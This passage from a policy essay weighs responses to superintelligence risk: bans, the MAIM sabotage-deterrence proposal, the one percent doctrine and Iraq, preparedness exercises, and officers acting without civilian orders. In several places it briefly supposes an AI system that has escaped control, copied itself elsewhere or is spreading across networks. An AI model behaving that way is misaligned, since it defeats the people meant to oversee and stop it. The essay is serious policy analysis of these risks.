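4. Governments should therefore prohibit it until scientists and the public are satisfied.

The organisers list one former military chief among the prominent signatories: Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Fortune, 2025). His signature shows that someone who has held the most senior post in the American military can support a ban, but it does not show how many serving officers agree with him. Beall and Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, also signed, but both served in government as civilians.

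Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that enforcing the ban would require a global body with more or less unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz records the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One reply was that governments already ban unsafe technologies without such a body. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. He has a point, because a country does not gain a decisive weapon by breaking them.

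In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary halt to fail for a similar reason. Militaries want some of the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Without a way to verify compliance, a treaty could not be enforced.

A slower pace might be easier to agree on than a ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a group including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in July 2026 that the major powers agree to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Beall also wants a "grand bargain" with China, because he thinks no country can build advanced AI that it can reliably steer. He would combine it with faster military adoption and tighter export controls, so one person can hold several of these positions at once.

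Someone would also have to decide when to lift a ban. If governments appointed a panel of scientists, the panel could lift it too early or too late. JASON's scientists, after all, saw little reason in 2017 to spend much on AGI. A ban is also a policy for the years before a crisis, and it would not help a commander stop a system that had already escaped.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect countries to protect themselves by threatening each other's AI projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument can be put this way:

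1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. The rivals cannot trust that state to avoid both outcomes.
3. They can find its AI projects and disable them without starting a wider war.
4. They will therefore threaten to do so, and the threat will discourage bids for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that begins with spying and moves up to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, then missile strikes on data centres. They think strikes are probably unnecessary. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities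 and allow inspections.

The proposal is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. The forecast is plausible at the lower end of the ladder, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. It is much less certain that threats would stop anybody.

Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line, whereas AI development has no obvious equivalent. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, concludes that the present version of the proposal does not meet established conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a government that stops a project voluntarily is about as badly off as one that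 loses it to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Schmidt and Wang did not sign. They say the scheme has a red line, which is AI that designs its own successors without people. They also argue that it does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would disable a project before it was finished. They answer Rehman and colleagues by saying that sabotage would be useful even against a government that could not be deterred, since it would slow the project and show how far others were ready to go. They think most of the remaining criticisms apply to any race to superintelligence.

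The reply about red lines is fairly good, as long as spies could tell when people had stopped directing the research. The reply to Rehman and colleagues weakens the case for deterrence more than it seems to. If sabotage only delays a determined government, it is a series of attacks on a rival rather than a stand-off that keeps the peace. Secret sabotage also makes a poor threat. Hendrycks and colleagues like it partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone attacked. But if a government blames its own engineers, the sabotage hasn't warned it of anything. A government may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

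The method could also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race but warn that AI companies may learn to resist hackers and spies. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Beall, who is hawkish on China, describes talk of bombing data centres as irresponsible.

Even a perfect strike would not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep the risk of losing control near three in a million, the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb, though Hans Bethe disputed that story. Bombing a nuclear-armed country would surely carry a risk above that limit.

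### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

The United States has acted on a small probability before while distrusting institutions. In November 2001 the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. He added that the point was the response, not the analysis.

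Suskind thought this way of thinking helped lead to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It explains only part of the decision, because the government did not tell the public that there was a 1% chance Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had them, and American intelligence agencies told Congress that autumn that it had chemical and biological weapons. The doctrine may have made officials less interested in checking these claims, since a small probability would have been enough for them.

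Officials distrusted some institutions much more than others. A Pentagon office produced its own assessments of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda because its staff thought the CIA was too cautious. Cheney warned that sending UN inspectors back would give "false comfort". The inspectors returned anyway in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stockpiles, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

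Cheney's doubt was clearly misplaced. He underestimated the inspectors and overestimated the intelligence agencies, at least on weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. There was good reason to keep inspecting because, as defenders of the invasion can say, Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before and nobody could be sure it would not do so again.

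The doctrine leaves out how unlikely the threat may be and the risk that a strike itself creates. As an invented example, suppose a rival's AI project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it. The strike then removes half a percentage point of risk. If it also has a 1% chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war, it adds twice as much risk as it removes. In general, striking makes sense only when p × s is greater than w, where p is the chance of the catastrophe, s is the chance that the strike prevents it, and w is the chance that the strike causes an equal one. A leader who rounds p up to 100% and ignores w will nearly always strike.

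Chinese or Russian officials who distrusted American AI companies could apply the same doctrine to data centres in Virginia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war to watching others pull ahead.

### Preparing for several futures

RAND's researchers have mostly recommended preparation. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) note that presidents seldom choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope for a predictable relationship with Moscow. They want leaders to plan for AI crises whether or not they expect AI to live up to its promise. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers should guard against the worst outcomes of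 AGI even if they don't know whether it is possible.

1. Nobody can know how AI will develop or which institutions will cope with it.
2. Some measures, such as backups, legal powers and tested plans, would help in most of the possible futures.
3. These measures cost little compared with a crisis, and they leave other choices open.
4. Governments should therefore start on them now, without waiting for the forecasts to improve.

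*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and argues that resilience can win the AI competition between countries. Jackson borrows Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents and expects AI agents to cause them regularly. Jackson argues that a country that adopts AI first will benefit sooner, but accidents will reduce those benefits.

In an invented example, two countries each gain 100 units a year from advanced AI. The first starts at once and loses 50 a year to accidents, while the second starts two years later but loses only 20. The first keeps 50 a year and the second keeps 80, so the second country's total gains overtake the first's five years and four months after the first country starts. Hegseth's strategy assumes that speed wins, but in this example the country that starts first leads only until then.

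The result holds only if the first country does nothing decisive with its two-year lead. If it could use the lead to disarm the second country, or if one of its accidents killed everybody, there would be no long competition. Jackson is writing about the many futures between abundance and extinction, and resilience matters less at those extremes. Preparation also postpones some choices without settling them, so a president with excellent backups may still have to decide whether to order a shutdown.

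### Whether exercises improve real responses

The case for preparation depends on plans and exercises working. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from air combat over Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, US Navy pilots shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for each one they lost. The Navy then opened the Topgun school, where pilots fought realistic mock battles and instructors analysed their mistakes. When heavy air fighting resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to 1, while the Air Force, which had no such school at the time, stayed at about 2 to 1. The Navy had also improved its missiles, so the school may not account for all of the improvement. And its pilots were practising a known skill against a known kind of enemy, which nobody can yet do for an AI system out of control.

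Evidence about emergencies is less clear. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The city's hospitals and emergency services had practised for mass casualties, but they were also lucky that the bombs went off near a medical tent, on a public holiday, in a city with several trauma centres. A 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises, by Skryabina and colleagues, found that exercises tended to improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but few of the studies showed that people then did better in a real emergency.

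An exercise can also find a fault that nobody repairs. In May 2016 Greater Manchester's emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack, and the police officer in charge of the first response was overloaded and hard to reach. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The officer in that role was overloaded again, and the fire service took more than two hours to arrive. The public inquiry criticised the police for not learning from the exercise. The United States had much the same experience with the Crimson Contagion exercise and the pandemic that followed.

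Exercises seem to help most when people repeat them, get honest feedback and have somebody with the power to fix what went wrong. Plans for AI still go out of date unusually quickly, and one written around the abilities of January's models may be wrong by autumn.

### What each response relies on

Everyone who holds one of these four positions distrusts some institution, and everyone relies on another.

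| Response | What its supporters distrust | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Move faster | Slow testing and purchasing | Testers who can find a dangerous fault within weeks |
| Halt development | Companies and governments in competition | Inspectors who can find secret projects, and governments that will act on what they find |
| Sabotage a rival | The rival's intentions, or its ability to control its AI | Spies who judge the project correctly, and leaders on both sides who keep the conflict small |
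| Prepare | Forecasts | Officials who keep plans current and repair the faults that exercises reveal |

General pessimism about institutions doesn't help a leader choose between a treaty and a military strike. Someone who thinks governments are too incompetent to verify a treaty should not assume that the same governments can identify the right data centre, hit it and stop there. Hegseth faces the same difficulty, because he trusts the Pentagon to manage imperfect AI but not its own paperwork. Small teams at the front may be better than headquarters, as he could answer, but they cannot test a frontier model either.

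The responses differ more in what happens when the institution fails. An out-of-date plan wastes money and may make leaders complacent, but they can still try something else. If a halt fails because one side cheats, the honest side falls behind. A badly tested model may kill the wrong people before anyone notices the fault, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could start a war that nobody can stop. The less leaders trust their institutions, the more they should prefer steps that do limited harm if those institutions fail.

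This favours preparation but does not rule out the other options. Better testing would make faster adoption safer, and inspectors need years of practice before a halt could depend on them. Sabotage is harder to justify, because even if it were more accurate, the victim would still have reasons to retaliate.

### Whether an officer may depart from civilian direction

American law gives little support to officers who act without the government because they think it is about to fail. Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones, and a foolish order can still be lawful. Members of the Joint Chiefs can take their disagreement to the President, and officers can answer honestly when Congress asks. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, did so in February 2003 when he told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Civilian leaders dismissed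 his estimate, and he did not try to stop the war.

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, defends obedience by arguing that civilians have a right to be wrong. Which risks a country should run is a political choice, and voters can remove politicians who choose badly but not generals. Officers also have incomplete information. LeMay did not know in 1962 about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, and the officials in Jeffrey Friedman's surveys were often wrong when they felt certain.

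The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of people who could start one, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 commanders could each start an unauthorised attack, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is necessary. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Under a rule that lets any officer attack if they sincerely believe it is necessary, the most alarmed officer makes the decision.

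Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, argued the opposite in a 2010 article for *Joint Force Quarterly*. He wrote that an officer is sometimes obliged to disobey even a legal order if it is likely to do grave harm to the country, the armed forces or the troops. An existential threat seems to strengthen his argument. The right to be wrong that Feaver describes makes sense partly because a country can survive a mistake and elect someone better, which would be impossible if the mistake ended in extinction.

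That is a serious objection to unconditional obedience, but it applies to officers' mistakes too, and an unauthorised strike could be the irreversible mistake. Milburn was defending refusal, which is easier to justify. If a general refuses to launch a doubtful attack, the President can still find somebody who will, but once an officer has launched one, nobody else can decide against it. The difference is smaller if the order is to disconnect a system that is spreading by the minute, because a refusal may also be impossible to undo. None of these arguments applies to an officer who merely expects a committee to be slow.

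Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Critics accused him of going behind President Trump's back. Milley told the Senate that he had coordinated the calls with the offices of the defence secretaries of the time and was conveying what he knew to be the President's intentions. Christopher Miller, who was acting secretary in January, said he had never authorised such a call. Milley was doing his job if his own account is right, but if Miller's is right, Milley sent a sensible message without the authority he needed, and the next general to do so might send a worse one.

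Governments can reduce the temptation to act without authorization by deciding beforehand what officers may do alone. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower secretly allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. That was a frightening amount of power to delegate, and an AI emergency should require much less. A president could let a named commander disconnect military networks for six hours without asking, require a report within the first hour, and forbid any action against another country. A commander who used that power would still be following civilian direction, even if no civilian leader could be reached at the time.
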